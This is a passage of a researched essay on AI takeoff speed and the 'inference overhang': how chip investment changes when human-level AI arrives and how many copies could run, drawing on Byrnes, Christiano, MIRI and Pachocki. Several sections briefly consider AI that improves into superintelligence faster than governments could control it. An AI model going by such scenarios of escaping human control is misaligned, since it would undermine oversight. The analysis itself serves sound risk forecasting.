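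If Anyone Builds It, a website from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats the chip plan as proof that the overhang argument was an excuse for rushing ahead. That may be right about Altman's motives, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Some people defended the plan by arguing that if companies put each new chip to work as soon as they got it, growth would be faster but still continuous. Weaker AI systems would already be doing much of the most valuable work when a human-level system arrived, so that system would have less left to take over suddenly. Developers would also learn about problems as they went along.

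Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that speeding up AI doesn't always make takeoff slower. If a century of progress in every technology happened overnight, takeoff would take a day. If everyone hibernated for 20 years and then carried on as before, takeoff would be just as fast as without the break. Faster progress makes takeoff more gradual only if it doesn't relieve the bottleneck on the most powerful systems. Many people who expect language models to reach human level think the main bottleneck is the supply of chips. Byrnes argued that making chips plentiful is the last thing they should do if they want a slow takeoff.

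MIRI points out that a finished training run frees chips. It also objects that the first human-level system might quickly make itself obsolete. Even if that system needed a large share of the world's computing power, it might discover algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand smarter systems run. A person uses only about 100 watts, while a single H100 with its share of other equipment needs about 1,450. New chip designs would take time to matter because factories would have to make the chips, but a better algorithm could run on installed chips almost immediately. A larger number of installed chips could run more copies.

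Chips freed by a training run probably wouldn't sit idle. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August 2026, the company's total chip use barely changed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. But if a company can reassign chips within a week, it could move them to a human-level model just as quickly.

### What ten times as many chips would change

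A simple hypothetical model, not taken from any of these writers, illustrates when early investment adds to the inference overhang. In a high-investment world, AI companies have ten times as many chips at every date as in a low-investment world. The number of chips triples each year in both worlds, roughly as global AI computing power did in 2025.

Suppose first that human-level AI depends on a method nobody has found yet, and that researchers find it on the same date in both worlds. If the low-investment world has enough chips to run 1 million copies on the first day, the high-investment world has enough for 10 million. If the low-investment world tripled its fleet each year, it would need about 2.1 years to build as many chips. It also has more unspent money, so it might build faster once people saw what the new AI could do. But even if its fleet grew tenfold a year, it would take a year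 to reach 10 million copies. In this idea-limited case, early investment shrinks the spending overhang and creates a larger, faster-acting inference overhang.

The result is very different if human-level AI arrives when developers have enough computing power to train it. Better methods steadily reduce the amount they need. If that amount falls threefold each year while the number of chips triples, the ratio of computing power needed to computing power available falls ninefold each year. Having ten times as many chips then brings human-level AI forward by log 10 / log 9, or about 1.05 years.

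The methods are less advanced at that earlier date, so training takes 3.2 times as much computation (3^1.05), and the high-investment world has 3.2 times as many chips when it reaches human level as the low-investment world has when it gets there a year later. But running a copy also takes more computation at the earlier date. If that amount also falls threefold a year, each copy needs 3.2 times as much, so both worlds can run 1 million copies on the day they reach human level.

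The high-investment world also has less room to expand afterwards. Suppose that spending in either world would never buy more than 100 times as many chips as the low-investment world has on its first day. The low-investment world could then expand its fleet 100-fold, but the high-investment world could expand only about 32-fold. In this compute-limited case, early investment shrinks the spending overhang without adding to the inference overhang. That is roughly what Christiano and Altman hoped for, although it leaves a year less to prepare.

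### When costs fall at different rates

The two effects cancel only if training and running costs fall at the same rate. Let g be the yearly growth in chips, a the yearly fall in the computation needed for training, and b the yearly fall in the computation needed to run a copy. If early investment multiplies the number of chips by m, then:

years gained = log m / log(g × a)

change in copies on the first day = (a / b)^(years gained)

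The table uses ten times as many chips and threefold yearly growth.

| What limits arrival | Yearly fall in training computation | Yearly fall in running computation | Arrival moves forward by | Copies on the first day, compared with low investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missing method | Any | Any | Nothing | 10 times as many |
| Computing power | 3-fold | 3-fold | 12.6 months | The same |
| Computing power | 3-fold | 9-fold | 12.6 months | 0.32 times as many |
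| Computing power | 3-fold | None | 12.6 months | 3.2 times as many |
| Computing power | 6.3-fold | 3-fold | 9.4 months | 1.8 times as many |

If running costs fall faster than training costs, a year's delay makes each copy much cheaper to run but shrinks the training cluster by less. Earlier arrival then means fewer copies, so early investment shrinks both overhangs. If training costs fall faster, early investment adds some copies, but far fewer than in the idea-limited case.

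The actual rates are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that training efficiency improves about threefold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better methods reduce running costs at about the same rate. Those figures match the row in which the number of copies doesn't change. Chan and colleagues' faster estimate for training, a doubling every 4.5 months, gives the last row. Prices have recently fallen much faster than threefold a year, but that drop overstates how many more copies an installed chip can run.

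More chips might also help researchers find a missing method. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that new algorithms tend to come from people with access to a lot of compute. He is chief scientist at OpenAI, which has invested on that assumption for years. If he is right, early investment brings the discovery forward, and compute partly limits when arrival happens, even if it depends on a new idea.

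Suppose early investment provides ten times as many chips and brings the discovery of a completely new kind of AI forward by six months. Suppose also that chip fleets triple each year and running costs fall threefold a year. The high-investment world could then run 3.3 times as many copies of the new AI on its first day than the low-investment one could. This advantage would disappear if the discovery came 1.05 years earlier instead of six months. But improvements to current models might not reduce the cost of running a completely new kind of AI. If they didn't reduce it at all, the discovery would have to come 2.1 years earlier to cancel the advantage.

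In the compute-limited rows, all the extra chips help with training. Chips built to serve customers may not, because they could be spread across many small data centres with slow connections or belong to a cloud company that doesn't train models. Such chips increase the number of copies that can run on the first day without making that day come sooner, as in the idea-limited case. They may still help training indirectly, because customers' payments help fund training clusters. But chips that can only serve customers are the kind of early investment most likely to add to the inference overhang.

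The model counts copies, which exaggerates the jump in useful work, because weaker models would already be using the chips.

### A new method in a world full of chips

Byrnes (2025) describes the most extreme idea-limited scenario in *Foom & Doom 1*. He doubts that language models will ever do things like start a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He expects someone to discover a different kind of learning algorithm, one that resembles the brain's and needs very little computing power. By then, the world would have spent years building chips for language models.

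Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. The genome is too small to hold much detailed knowledge, and human brains have changed little since before farming, yet people have since invented science, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple learning algorithm can produce such abilities. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, but many researchers are trying to find out.

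Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, estimated how much computing power such an algorithm would need. Signals cross the brain's synapses (the connections between its cells) about 10^13 to 10^14 times per second in total. If imitating each crossing takes about one arithmetic operation, a human-level AI needs at most 10^14 FLOP per second. He suspected the real number was much lower, since running an algorithm directly takes far less work than simulating the cells that run it. For example, a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them.

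He gave a 75 percent chance that a single gaming PC from early 2023 could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, after a few years of work on the AI's efficiency. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 108 people gave a median estimate of 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second for the computing power needed. That is 3,000 times his upper figure, although their question used a less demanding definition of human-level AI.

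The size of the overhang depends heavily on which estimate is right. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, enough for 20 copies at Byrnes's upper figure, but its memory would hold fewer. Byrnes estimated that a brain stores no more than about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, so an H100's 80 gigabytes could hold six copies that had each learned different things. The 40 to 45 million H100-equivalents probably running at the end of 2026 could then run 240 to 270 million copies. Byrnes also expects hundreds of millions. At the Metaculus figure, each copy would need 150 H100s, so the same fleet could run only about 300,000.

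Hardly any of those copies would run on the chips used for training. Byrnes thinks that training from scratch to an adult level might take a couple of weeks, rather than the decades people need, because many chips could share the work. Getting 20 years of experience in two weeks means learning 520 times as fast as a person. If learning at human speed takes 10^14 FLOP per second, training would need about 26 H100s, which could afterward run about 520 copies. A language model's training cluster can run many copies by itself, but here almost the entire overhang would consist of chips that others had bought for other purposes.

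A small team could rent some of them. An H100 rented for $3.28 an hour in September 2026, so with six copies on each chip, a copy would cost about 55 cents an hour. A team could run 100,000 copies for about $55,000 an hour if it could find nearly 17,000 H100s to rent. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once the method was known, so governments couldn't control it by watching a few large data centres.

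### How fast the new method would improve

Byrnes expects the new method to take zero to two years to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence, an AI that can figure things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He guesses that this might take no more than 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in the AI 2027 scenario, which is based on language models.

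The difference comes from how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models become useful quickly because they imitate human writing, but he thinks this also limits how far they can go. The new kind would have to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Reaching human level would take most of the effort, and very little would then stop it from going further, so takeoff could be sharp even if the AI did no research on improving itself.

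The old argument that early investment uses up the overhang hardly matters in this scenario. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that it was already far too late to prevent an overhang, because enough chips existed. On his assumptions, a tenth of today's fleet could still run about 25 million copies of the AI, roughly a thousand times the number of people who work on the most advanced AI. Cutting investment now would make the jump smaller, but it would still be large.

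### Whether the chips would suit the method

In the debate over Altman's plans, an engineer who works on AI chips argued that chips built for language models might run a very different algorithm badly. Such chips work with low-precision numbers, and designers choose the connections between chips to suit the models that companies already sell. He thought it very unlikely that they could run a superintelligence with a very different or much larger design.

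Byrnes replied that the owners of new chip factories would make whatever sold best, including more general chips. Even if they made only AI chips, other factories would have more capacity left for general ones, and prices would fall.

On Byrnes's numbers, the chips would have to suit the new algorithm very poorly to remove the overhang. If they ran at only 1 percent of their normal speed, the world's fleet could still run 8 to 9 million copies. Memory could be a tighter limit. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses. If each synapse took one byte and every copy needed its own set, a single copy would fill 1,250 H100s, and the whole fleet could run only 32,000 to 36,000 copies. Byrnes thinks most of that information is redundant, but nobody will know until the algorithm exists.

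### Whether anyone would see it coming

In the 2021 debate, Christiano doubted that a "weird powerful prototype" could go straight from doing nothing to changing the world. Developers want useful products, so they would probably find a way to make money from an early version. If that version were less capable than a person, they could make it larger, run it faster or use many copies of it. Byrnes expects these same advantages to make the new AI superhuman, but developers could use them earlier to make up for its weaknesses.

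Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff needs something that stays hard to improve. That thing would have to let the new method do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of anything that would. If researchers did get stuck, he adds, they could look for tricks in about 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

He also thinks early versions would attract little attention because language models would already do everything those versions could. The early versions would need so little computing power that their developers wouldn't have to sell them to pay for more. As language models improve, a new method has to achieve more before anyone notices it, but it also has less left to change when it arrives.

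Byrnes admits that profitable technologies rarely stay undiscovered for years and then appear suddenly. His exceptions include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. To show how long an important idea can stay out of reach, he also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem then unsolved despite a $1 million prize. A proof made with AI settled it in November 2026. That fits his point that a long search can end abruptly, but it is also some evidence against his low opinion of current AI's ability to help find new ideas.

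### Whether language models would get there first

In 2025, Byrnes expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines or programming software. That view was hard to defend by late 2026, when OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of their two- to four-hour research tasks without help. Pachocki wrote in September that, based on internal results, he strongly expected progress to continue at its current speed until AI was improving itself.

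This progress doesn't prove that language models will reach human level without a new method. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August, but that people still set the research priorities and decided which ideas to pursue. Choosing a promising idea that nobody else takes seriously is probably the hardest part of finding a new kind of AI. Nobody has reported a language model building a billion-dollar company by itself.

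If language models do reach human level first, the fleet will already be full of capable workers when a better method appears. A method that needed a thousandth of the computing power could still let the same chips run a thousand times as many workers. Byrnes similarly thinks that if language models discovered the new method themselves, this would do little to soften the takeoff that followed. The main difference would be who had the method first. An unknown research group would have to rent chips, while a company whose own agents made the discovery could start using it on one of the largest fleets in the world.
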